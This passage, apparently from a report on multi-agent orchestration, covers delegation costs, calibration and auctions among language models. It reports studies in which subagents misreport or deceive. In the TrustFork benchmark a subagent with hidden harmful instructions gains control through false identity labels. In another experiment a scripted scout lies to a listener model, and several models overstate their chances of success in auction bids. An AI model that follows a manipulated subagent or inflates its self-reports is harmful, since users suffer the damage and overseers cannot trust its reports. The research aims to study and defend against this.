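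Neither method accounts for whether enough tasks remain to make the learning worthwhile. The orchestrator can calculate this directly. If the same two coders charge equal prices, trying the new one once solves 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 fewer tasks on average, because its expected success rate is 50%. Even if it succeeds, its estimate rises only to 2/3, or 67%, which is still below the known coder's 70%. The orchestrator would return to the known coder either way, so a single trial has no later benefit to offset the expected loss.

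Two successes would raise the estimate to 3/4. Consider a test that stops at the first failure or after two successes. The first trial costs 0.2. Half the time there is a second trial, which costs 0.70 − 0.67 = 0.033, or about 0.017 on average. The whole test therefore costs about 0.217 of a solved task. The chance of two successes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the new coder then does better by 0.05 on each further task. If N tasks remain after the test, the gain equals the cost when

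N × 1/3 × 0.05 = 0.217, so N = 13.

The test adds about 1.5 solved tasks on average when 100 tasks remain, but with only 5 left, the orchestrator should stay with the coder it knows.

The break-even point is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to about 10 tasks if the orchestrator keeps monitoring the new coder after the test and drops it at its first later failure. If a solved task is worth 10 and the new coder costs 1 less, it needs only a 60% success rate to be the better choice. One success is then enough to change the decision, and a single trial breaks even at 3 further tasks. An operator whose past new coders have averaged an 80% success rate has no reason to start from a uniform prior and should use the new coder straight away.

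### When exploring is unacceptable

The reasoning so far fails for tasks that nobody can undo, because it treats a failed trial as a small loss that later successes can make up for. Suppose a subagent moves customer databases to new servers and succeeds 99% of the time. A failed move destroys data worth 1,000 and loses the 10 that a successful move would have earned. Giving one move to a newcomer with a uniform prior raises the chance of failure from 1% to 50%, for an added expected loss of 0.49 × 1,010, or about 495. Even a perfect newcomer would save only 0.01 × 1,010, or about 10, per move. A newcomer would also need 99 successes in a row before its estimated success rate passed 99%, which has a 1% chance under the uniform prior.

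A bandit method that uses only successes and failures would still assign some of these moves to the newcomer, so the orchestrator needs to remove unproven subagents from the list before it compares expected values. Bhatt and colleagues' framework allows such constraints. In their example, a high-risk decision can go only to a human, however well an AI agent scores.

The orchestrator can often get the evidence another way, by letting the newcomer move a copy of the database while the known subagent moves the real one. This takes one extra run and doesn't risk deleting customer data. It works less well when the action has to reach the outside world, as with a payment or an email to a customer. Exploring also makes little sense for a one-off job, or when nobody can tell whether the work was right.

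### Deciding not to delegate

The orchestrator can also do the work itself. Delegation adds work because the orchestrator has to explain the task and read the report, and the subagent has to learn the problem. Anthropic attributes its figure of 3 to 10 times as many tokens to copied context, messages between agents and summaries. In one of its experiments, four agents acting as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

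The team that fixed the phone-number bug had almost the same structure. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context it requires rather than by role, so the agent that plans a fix should also write it and its tests. Under that advice, one agent should have done both the planning and the coding. The checker could stay separate because it can test the software's behavior without knowing how the coder arrived at the change.

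In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* went further and urged companies to remove many of their existing subagents. Companies tend to build one for each department, and details get lost as work passes between them. In several deployments that Anthropic compared, a single agent with skills (sets of instructions loaded only when needed) frequently produced better work than a team, often faster and at lower cost. One customer's single agent ran about twice as fast. Anthropic would keep subagents where one agent's context gets so full that its work measurably suffers, where several tasks can run in parallel with fresh contexts, or where one agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions.

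Anthropic gives no customer names or quality scores with its advice, which also promotes its own migration tools. But it charges by the token, so it has no obvious interest in telling customers to use fewer tokens. Some outside evidence also supports the advice. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade report on the advice, the testing company Vals AI found in early October that teams of agents gave hardly better results at clearly higher cost.

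Merging agents can also introduce errors. KIberblick describes a customer-support agent that became faster after a merger but began answering a question about delivery dates without looking up the answer, which the shipping specialist would have done. Anthropic therefore suggests merging one subagent at a time and running about ten sample tasks, several times each, after each merge. Ten tasks are enough to catch a procedure that has stopped working completely, but far too few to detect a modest decline.

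Using subagents can also add unnecessary text to the orchestrator's own context. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a coding session with four subagents, two of which had to learn the same part of the code separately. To check on their progress, the orchestrator twice loaded a subagent's entire transcript, which was tens of thousands of tokens long. The extra text adds to the cost of every later turn and makes relevant information harder to find. The orchestrator judged this the most expensive mistake of the session, but Garg had no token counts to confirm it. He recommends grouping tasks that need the same knowledge and not fetching transcripts for a simple status report.

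Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests, as a rule of thumb, delegating a coding task when it involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts.

### A strong orchestrator with cheaper workers

Extra tokens matter less if a cheaper model uses them. At standard prices, Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens read and Sonnet 5 costs $3, so a Sonnet worker can read about 3.3 times as much as Fable for the same price. At the low end of Anthropic's 3-to-10 range, using Sonnet would roughly break even, and above that it would cost more than using Fable.

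In the best published cases, however, the overhead is much smaller. In *Coordinator pattern*, Brad Abrams of Anthropic (2026) reports testing the arrangement on a question about the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, which required twenty facts from official web pages. A Fable 5 orchestrator with Sonnet 5 workers was about 2.5 times cheaper and 3 times faster than Fable 5 alone, though both setups read about the same amount. Sonnet 5 was then at an introductory price of $2. At the standard price, the team would still be about 1.7 times cheaper, even if the workers had accounted for its entire cost.

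The comparison holds only because Abrams told the solo agent to confirm every fact from two sources. Without that instruction, the solo agent read one source per fact and cost less than the team. Splitting the job into more, narrower pieces also raised the team's cost, since each worker has a fixed set-up cost. Both the solo agent and the team included a wrong park, because Fable 5 listed the parks from memory and put Kings Canyon in tenth place instead of Great Smoky Mountains. The workers then verified facts about Kings Canyon. More workers would not have helped, because no agent was assigned to check the list.

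On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web research questions, the same pairing reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration* gives the underlying figures as 86.8% correct at $18.53 per question for the pairing and 90.8% at $40.56 for Fable 5 alone. Using Fable 5 throughout therefore costs $22.03 more per question and adds 4 percentage points. Under the expected-value rule, it is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than $22.03 / 0.04, or about $550.

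The result reversed on easier questions. Claude Fast, which sells add-ons for Claude Code, reports an experiment by Anthropic's Lance Martin on questions that each needed about 0.37 million tokens of reading, against 31 million in the full benchmark. Mixing the two models on these questions added 60% to the cost and improved nothing, because each handoff costs about the same however much work it saves. In Claude Fast's example, the orchestrator writes a 2,000-token brief and the worker returns a 2,000-token report, which costs 15.6 cents at standard prices. Each million tokens that Sonnet reads in Fable's place saves $7, so the handoff pays for itself after about 22,000 tokens, roughly the length of a few long web pages. The break-even point is higher if the worker reads more than Fable would have.

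The cheap model can also take the lead and ask the expensive one for advice. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 5, consulting Fable 5 about once per task, reached about 92% of Fable's performance on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost. The timing of the advice may matter. In another of Martin's experiments, the ideas Fable ranked higher at the start tended to work less well. Its advice helped more during the task, when Sonnet was stuck making small improvements to one approach. This is one engineer's experiment, but it suggests saving some of the budget for advice from the expensive model once there are results to look at.

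### Assigning work in advance

An orchestrator that divides up a search has to guess where the results will be. Anthropic's August study compared such a division with giving 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum. The 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. In the comparison group, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the 45 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

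That is about 10 flaws per million tokens compared with 3, but roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The larger group's advantage may therefore come mostly from its freedom to search elsewhere rather than from the forum or the reviews. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to let independent agents search elsewhere too.

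Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But adding the independent search to the group's work yielded 9 new flaws for 6.5 million tokens. The group was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 more with the same tokens. The independent search was a better use of those tokens only if its 9 flaws, all in code that the operator had picked out as central, mattered more than the 64.

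Putting one agent in charge made little difference in another of Anthropic's experiments. Groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game under one of three prompts. The first told them to form teams, the second specified which teams to form, and the third named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. All three produced bad games that were hard to understand and didn't run at human speed. The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely by avoiding one another's files, and only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their work. The experiment is weak evidence against having an orchestrator, though, because the benefits of a better division of labour would be hard to detect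 when every game is bad.

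## How language models judge their subagents in practice

The calculations so far assume an orchestrator that records its subagents' success rates and compares them. A language model acting as orchestrator often has no such record. It sees a label for each subagent (the name, model family or quality tier that the harness shows) and perhaps a short description. During the job it also sees what the subagents report. Several experiments have tested how much weight orchestrators give to the label and how much to the evidence in these reports.

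### Which models they call

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B as orchestrators, giving each the same four models to call: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each orchestrator worked through 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and was told to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B passed the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, while GPT-5 called either itself or GPT-5-mini in 98%.

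The paper's appendix swaps the names of the two biases. It calls Qwen3-8B's habit "self-enhancement bias", which means favouring one's own variants, and GPT-5's habit "other-enhancement bias". GPT-5 is unrelated to Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5. The paper's introduction uses the names correctly.

We can't tell from the pilot whether the orchestrators were choosing models by name or judging their ability well. GPT-5 was probably the strongest of the four on such problems, so calling it often may have been sensible, though expensive. The main experiment is more informative because it used a larger pool, and each model came with a description that another model had written after seeing it attempt ten sample tasks. The table gives the number of calls per task to four of the models, averaged over three benchmarks, and the team's score on Humanity's Last Exam.

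| Orchestrator | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 37.1 |

Llama mostly called its own model, even though GPT-5 scored 23.4 on the exam without tools and Llama scored 3.8. Not every model favoured its own family, since Qwen3-8B mostly called GPT-5 when it could have called Qwen3-32B. Delegating saved money but made GPT-5 do much worse. It scored 35.1 on the exam with only web search and a code interpreter, and 21.2 when it could also delegate to other models.

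Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, using a reward for correct answers that also took account of cost, speed and the user's preferences about tools. They varied the available models and their prices from task to task so that the orchestrator couldn't learn to rely on a single model. Training raised its exam score from 30.6 to 37.1 and cut the average cost per question from 27.6 cents to 9.2.

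The trained orchestrator also did best with a pool of models not used in its training, scoring 22.0 on the exam against 12.6 for the untrained version. But with the new pool it cost only 8% less than the untrained version, compared with 67% less with the original pool. Much of the saving may depend on training with the same models, or on having a cheap and capable one like GPT-5-mini to call.

### When a model's name is good evidence

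Judging a subagent by its model name can be reasonable, because an orchestrator that has never worked with the subagent may still know how the subagent's model scored on published tests. If it ignored those scores, it would have to start with the same estimated success rate for a leading model and a tiny one.

Suppose two subagents disagree about whether a database change is safe. The first runs on a model that gets 90% of such questions right and says the change is safe. The second runs on a model that gets 70% right and says it isn't. If their errors are independent, the first is right and the second wrong 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of the time. Given that they disagree, the first is right with probability

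0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 79%.

With nothing else to go on, the orchestrator should follow the better model. Now the second subagent tries the change on a copy of the database, and the test fails. Say that such a test fails for 95% of unsafe changes and 5% of safe ones. The probability that the first subagent is right drops to

(0.27 × 0.05) / (0.27 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.95) = 17%.

The name was a good reason to believe the first subagent before the test. An orchestrator that still sides with that subagent afterwards is wrongly giving the name more weight than a direct check of the answer.

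The name is also weaker evidence if it may be false. If there is a 25% chance that somebody has swapped the two labels, the 79% falls to 65% even before the test. A model's general reputation also often doesn't carry over to the task and the harness, as the reversal between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. Once the orchestrator has a few dozen results for the actual combination of model, tools and instructions, it should rely mainly on those.

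A subagent's name is evidence only of its ability, not of what it has read or what somebody has told it to do. A capable model with harmful instructions can do more damage than a weak one.

### When the label and the evidence conflict

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks. In each task, the orchestrator has four subagents. Three work for the user, and one has private instructions that lead towards harm, for example by disregarding security risks. The orchestrator can't change anything itself, so only a subagent it has authorised can do damage. Depending on the task, the orchestrator sees the subagents' true identities, false ones or none.

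Eight orchestrators produced 27,826 valid runs across three harnesses, with some orchestrators running in more than one. A language model judged the runs. On a sample of 96, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time on whether the risky subagent had kept control after being contradicted.

False labels increased the risky subagent's influence. When the display reversed which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator assigned the risky one work in 77.7% of tasks instead of 62.3%, and its response determined the actual changes in 25.3% instead of 18.1%. Swapping the displayed model names had a similar effect on who got the work, while reversing the quality tiers had little effect. In one run, the orchestrator permitted a subagent falsely shown as a member of its family to run a harmful tool, while the real family member could only inspect it, and another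 subagent checked the result after the damage was done.

Mao and colleagues also report a much larger effect, in which reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks where the orchestrator obtained the risky response from 25.9% to 74.6%. This result is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because a subagent that received work in 62.3% of tasks would be unlikely to respond in only 25.9%, unless the two percentages cover different sets of tasks.

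TrustFork can change a subagent's label without changing its model, but in the paper's side-by-side examples, the set of four models changes along with the label. Some of the difference between results with true and false labels may therefore come from the models.

When other evidence contradicted the risky subagent, the orchestrator still adopted or carried out the subagent's advice in 72.0% of runs, averaged over 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness, with rates from 48.0% to 100.0%. Such contradictions were uncommon. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, under 3% of the total, so some of the 16 rates probably rest on small samples.

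Acting on contradicted advice didn't reliably lead to harm. Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 did so in 92% and 100% of these runs, yet they had the lowest harm scores of the eight orchestrators in their harness. Perhaps they adopted only the harmless parts of the advice. Mao and colleagues conclude that a low harm score can hide a bad process. Both could be true, but the averages aren't enough to tell.

Making the orchestrator hear all four subagents, instead of letting it choose whom to ask, cut its adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share of tasks in which the risk reached the final result fell by only about five percentage points. When the orchestrator had to hear all four and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The benefit was limited partly because the extra responses often supported the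 dangerous recommendation. Hearing all four raised the share of tasks with evidence for it from 39.0% to 64.5%, and the share with evidence against it from 16.2% to 35.2%.

The risk reached the final result in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed its mind before the first action, and in 56.5% when it changed its mind later. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a subagent in the same model family, but in only 3.3% after one from another family. These comparisons are between runs that happened to go differently, so the tasks with late corrections may also have been harder.

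The harness caused some of the failures. The orchestrator could see a safer response in 65.6% of tasks in the OpenCode harness, 51.3% in Pi and only 20.0% in OpenClaw, even when the harness had started every subagent the orchestrator requested. If an orchestrator seems to ignore good advice, the operator should first check the trace to see whether the advice arrived.

### Hiding or replacing the label

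Mao and colleagues tried three remedies on one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in all three harnesses. They compared each remedy with the ordinary runs on eight measures of failure, which gives 24 comparisons.

Replacing the identities with neutral letters improved 20 of the 24. The score for overlooking security risks, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 6.2 to 9.1 points. But the score for harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two harnesses, from 17.6 to 18.1 in OpenCode and from 20.6 to 22.1 in Pi. It fell only in OpenClaw, from 16.7 to 14.4. Hiding identities made the orchestrator more alert to risks, but this experiment is weak evidence that it prevents harm.

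Proving that the identities were genuine did worse. The harm score rose in all three harnesses, most in OpenCode, where it reached 24.1. Proof of identity confirms which model a subagent runs on, but the risky subagent was dangerous because of its private instructions, and a genuine label may have made it look more trustworthy.

The last remedy required a check before any change. It improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw, where few safer responses reached the orchestrator. In OpenCode it also more than doubled the time per task, from 153 to 341 seconds.

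Hiding a model's name also discards information about its ability. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) supplies that information through separate rankings of the subagents by capability and by cost. The orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter model, receives these rankings with neutral identifiers in place of names. It learns through reinforcement how to split up a job and which subagent should do each part. The two subagents in its training pool ran on the same model with different limits on how much they could read, so the model's name wouldn't have distinguished them.

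During training, the orchestrator came to divide its calls differently depending on the task. The share it sent to the weaker, cheaper subagent rose from 59% to 75% on a set of maths problems and from 62% to 77% on GAIA's research questions, but fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. It beat the best rival method on each of seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It kept its lead when Liu and colleagues added a third, stronger subagent that it had not seen in training.

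These gains come from the whole training method, and Liu and colleagues don't compare the orchestrator with a version that sees real names, so the benefit of anonymity is unknown. If the operator ranks the subagents wrongly, or by general ability when the job needs a specialist, the rankings will mislead the orchestrator just as a famous name can.

Past results are a better basis for such descriptions. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) started with an orchestrator that chose among six cheaper models using descriptions written from public information, then gave it notes from earlier runs, including cards on how each model had performed. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, removing the cards lowered the average score across four tasks by 2.49 points, compared with 1.75 for removing the short practical tips and 1.22 for removing the notes on general workflow.

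The benefit is modest and may be smaller on new work, because the notes came from runs on the same benchmark. Notes from the wrong kind of task can lower scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the orchestrator, its score on a web research task rose from 19.05 to 23.60 with notes from that task, but fell to 11.42 with notes from a task about reading long documents.

### Combining what subagents report

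SwarmBench also measures how well orchestrators do other parts of the job. It has 400 problems in eight tasks, which Gao and colleagues group by the skill they mainly require: splitting up the work (decomposition), choosing and briefing subagents (delegation), or combining their results (aggregation). The orchestrator can't do the work itself. Averaging the reported scores within each group gives the following figures for six of the ten orchestrators:

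| Orchestrator | Decomposition | Delegation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 32.5 | 43.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.1 | 29.8 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.8 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.5 | 27.8 | 40.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.7 | 31.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.4 | 16.9 | 19.1 |

Kimi K2.5, whose developers trained it to create and direct subagents, ranked second of the ten orchestrators on delegation but ninth on aggregation. Scores are comparable only within a column. Delegation has the lowest scores, but two of its three tasks were so hard that no orchestrator scored above 11 on either. To compare the skills directly, Gao and colleagues had a language model grade how the orchestrators handled each skill. Aggregation received the lowest grades overall. The model's grades correlated fairly well with a human's (0.73 to 0.79).

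Aggregating subagents' reports is difficult partly because an orchestrator has to decide which subagents to believe. Anthropic tested this in its August 2026 study by having a model, called the listener, make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take. The listener couldn't observe the routes and depended on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

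The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could identify the liar by comparing them. If one scout says a road is clear and another says it is blocked, either could be lying. If a third also says it is blocked, the first is the likely liar, and the listener can discount its later reports. Claude Mythos 5 made the right choice about 85% of the time even when the liar lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. The listener had to judge by conduct, which the orchestrators in TrustFork often failed to do.

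Counting contradictions can identify a lying scout only if the honest scouts make mistakes independently. Three copies of one model may share a mistake and make the only correct scout look like the liar.

Anthropic's other experiment required the opposite skill. Groups of four agents on the same model chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have decided the choice in favour of the right one. Each agent voted after a discussion. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the difficulty lay in sharing and weighing the facts.

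A general instruction to be more suspicious of dissenters would help with the lying scout and hurt in the group decision, because in both cases one agent disagrees with the rest. Suppose an orchestrator faces 100 such disagreements, and the dissenter is lying in 50 of them and knows a decisive fact in the other 50. The orchestrator gets 50 right if it always sides with the majority or always sides with the dissenter. If it sides with the dissenter at random 30% of the time, it still gets 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 50 right on average. No fixed level of suspicion does better when the two cases are equally common.

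To do better, the orchestrator needs something that distinguishes the two cases, such as the dissenter's earlier accuracy or a check of its claim. A check that gives the right verdict 90% of the time would raise the score from 50 to 90. In the phone-number job, for example, only the checker objected to a change that had passed every test. The orchestrator could check the objection by looking at what the mobile app sends when it saves a user's settings, so it didn't need to decide how much it trusted the checker in general.

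A check can't help if the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it. Anthropic notes that people in groups often fail to volunteer such facts, or give up on them once the others agree with each other. An orchestrator can reduce this risk by asking each subagent what it found before showing it the others' conclusions, and by collecting facts instead of votes. This puts the orchestrator closer to the position of the single agent that had all the facts.

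## Asking subagents what they can do

Before assigning a task, an orchestrator can ask each subagent how likely it is to succeed and what resources the attempt would take. The subagent's answer, or self-report, can take the details of the task into account, while a performance record only gives an average over past tasks. Suppose a coding subagent has solved 70% of the bugs it has received. Its record gives the same 70% estimate for every new bug, but its real chance may be 95% if the bug is in a library whose manual it has already read, or close to zero if the bug appears only on a phone it can't test on.

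A self-report helps only if it adds information beyond the subagent's track record. A coder that solves 70% of its tasks and says "70%" before each one is perfectly calibrated, but the orchestrator could have read that number from the record. The orchestrator needs a coder that states higher chances for the tasks it goes on to solve than for the ones it fails.

### From the Contract Net to auctions

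The idea is much older than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of computers in which any machine with a task to hand out announces it and acts as its manager. Machines that meet the stated requirements send bids, and the manager awards a contract to the most suitable bidder. The winner may split the task further and become a manager itself. In Smith's main example, a network maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Managers ask for machines with sensors in the right place. Each sensor machine bids to the nearest manager, listing its position and sensors, and the manager chooses a group that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors.

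These bids don't include a price or a probability of success. A machine either has a sensor or doesn't, and all the machines serve the same system, so none gains by sending a false bid. But a language model's bid is a forecast, which can be wrong, and the model's owner may earn money if it wins.

Computer scientists ran into this problem when they designed auctions for unreliable contractors. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation in the Presence of Execution Uncertainty* (2014) gives the example of a film company that sends much of its rendering to PoorRender Ltd because of its very low prices. If the company also asks each contractor for its chance of finishing the job, the ordinary auction rules fail, because a contractor can win by overstating that chance. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013) explains that standard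 designs can handle contractors whose costs are private, but not those whose chance of failure is private too.

Cohen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran such auctions among language models in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, with self-interested agents bidding for successive steps of a task. Earlier theory assumed that every agent competes with perfect clones of itself. Without clones, the agents learned to adjust their bids to keep a profit, but they still completed tasks at a high rate and a low cost.

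### Why a market might choose better

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) models when an auction should beat a fixed assignment. The model has a strong, expensive agent H and a weaker, cheaper agent L. A solved task is worth more than either agent's cost, and an agent is paid only if it succeeds. Before bidding, each agent learns whether it can solve the task. If it can, it bids its cost; otherwise it stays out. The orchestrator takes the lowest bid.

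It follows that L does every task it can solve, H does the tasks that only H can solve, and nobody attempts the rest. Always using H would waste money on tasks that L could do, always using L would lose the tasks that only H can do, and running both would often pay for the same result twice. With the earlier figures (a solved task is worth 10, H succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 3, L succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 1, and their failures are independent), the market is worth

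0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 7.9

per task, compared with 6 for H alone and 5.6 for running both at once.

Fradkin and Krishnan don't compare the market with escalation, which was worth 7.4 in the same example if checking L's work was free. The market does better by only about 0.5, which comes from skipping attempts that would fail. But each agent has to study the task before it can bid, and if that lowers the payoff by 0.26 per agent, the advantage disappears.

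The argument depends most on the premise that agents can tell which tasks they can solve. Fradkin and Krishnan accept that perfect knowledge is unrealistic and say that an agent needs only some information the orchestrator lacks. To the objection that an operator could observe the few leading models for itself, they reply that performance varies from task to task in ways that are hard to predict, and that an outside owner knows things about its agent's tools and stored data that the orchestrator can't see. The second reply is stronger, because performance can vary by task without the model being able to predict how well it will do.

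### What a wrong forecast does to a bid

An agent that isn't sure of success has to put the risk into its price. Suppose it receives its bid if it succeeds, pays a penalty if it fails, and pays for its tokens either way. If its chance of success is p, it breaks even with a bid of

(token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

With a token cost of 0.20 and a penalty of 2, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time should bid

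(0.20 + 2 × 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75.

If the same agent claims 93%, its bid falls to

(0.20 + 2 × 0.07) / 0.93 = 0.37.

It would then win work that should go to a rival with the same token cost that actually succeeds 90% of the time, because the rival's break-even bid is 0.44. At a price of 0.37, the overconfident agent would also lose about 0.30 on each task. A mistake about tokens matters less here. If the agent reported its correct 80% success rate but expected to use a tenth of the tokens it needed, it would bid 0.53.

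Fradkin and Krishnan tested six models on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified. Before any attempt, they asked each model to estimate its chance of solving the task in one try and the number of tokens it would use. They turned these estimates into bids with the formula above and a penalty of $2. They then compared each bid with a random price limit between $0 and $1, and the model won if its bid was below the limit. The models never bid against one another, so the win rates don't add up to 100%.

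| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
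| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The first three models solved the same share of tasks, yet Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions as GPT-5.2. Token prices can't explain most of this gap. At a stated chance of success of 63.2%, the break-even bid is $1.16 even if tokens are free, so GPT-5.2 could win only on tasks where it stated a chance above 67%.

Fradkin and Krishnan also report that Gemini earned the most, at $0.30 per task, but this figure seems to leave out the penalty, so it is weak evidence that overconfidence is profitable. Gemini failed 19.4% of the tasks. If it won those auctions as often as the rest of its auctions, its penalties would come to 0.194 × 0.846 × 2 = $0.33 per task. Its income from solved tasks could average at most 0.806 × 0.50 = $0.40, because the payment is the random limit, which averages $0.50. That leaves less than $0.08 per task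 before the cost of tokens.

Fradkin and Krishnan used the Brier score to test whether the forecasts contained any information about individual tasks. The score is the average squared difference between the stated chance of success and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. They compared each model's score with the score from forecasting the average success rate every time. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat this baseline, by 6% and 2%. For the other four models, an orchestrator would have done better to ignore the self-report and use the record. These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may forecast better.

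### Showing a model its own history

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a short summary of its results on the other tasks. For one bug, they told Claude Opus 4.5 that it had solved 81.5% of 92 other tasks after predicting 76.6%, and that it typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it forecast. The summary also included the model's results on 21 other tasks from the same software project.

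With these summaries, the six models' average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. But their Brier score was still 2% worse than the score from stating the average success rate every time. The summaries corrected the overall level of the forecasts but did much less to help the models predict which tasks they would fail. Average profit in the simulated auctions hardly changed.

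Fradkin and Krishnan tested live bidding, but the results don't show whether it helped, because two runs of the same market differed by six tasks. On 50 tasks, a market of six models solved 29 in the first run and 23 in the second, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 24. Each system had up to two attempts per task, but the market had to give the second attempt to a different model. A single model that assigned the tasks centrally, using descriptions and past results, solved 27, and a market whose bidders saw their own history solved 28.

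### Correcting a report from outside

The orchestrator can correct a model's stated confidence itself instead of asking the model to do it. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) does this when it splits a question into steps and auctions each one. Every candidate model gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Agora replaces that number with an estimate based on how often the model was right when it gave similar numbers on similar tasks. The step goes to the model with the best balance of corrected confidence and cost.

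Zhou and colleagues measured the improvement by expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. For grok-4-1, the correction reduced the error from 0.222 to 0.023. The table gives the effect on the final scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
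|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (maths with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

The auction with raw confidence did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks. The correction helped on all five, though AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer is worth 3.3 points. Part of the gain over the single model comes from splitting up the question, which alone added 1.9 points on MMLU-Pro. On SciCode, the auction barely beat the single model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to calibration data from competitive programming, so an orchestrator may have to collect new calibration data before it takes on a new kind of work.

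An operator can make a simpler version of this correction by storing each self-report with the result. Suppose a coder solves 80% of its tasks. It says it is confident before 90% of the tasks it goes on to solve, but also before 60% of those it goes on to fail. When it says it is confident, its chance of success is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 86%.

When it says it isn't, its chance is

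(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%.

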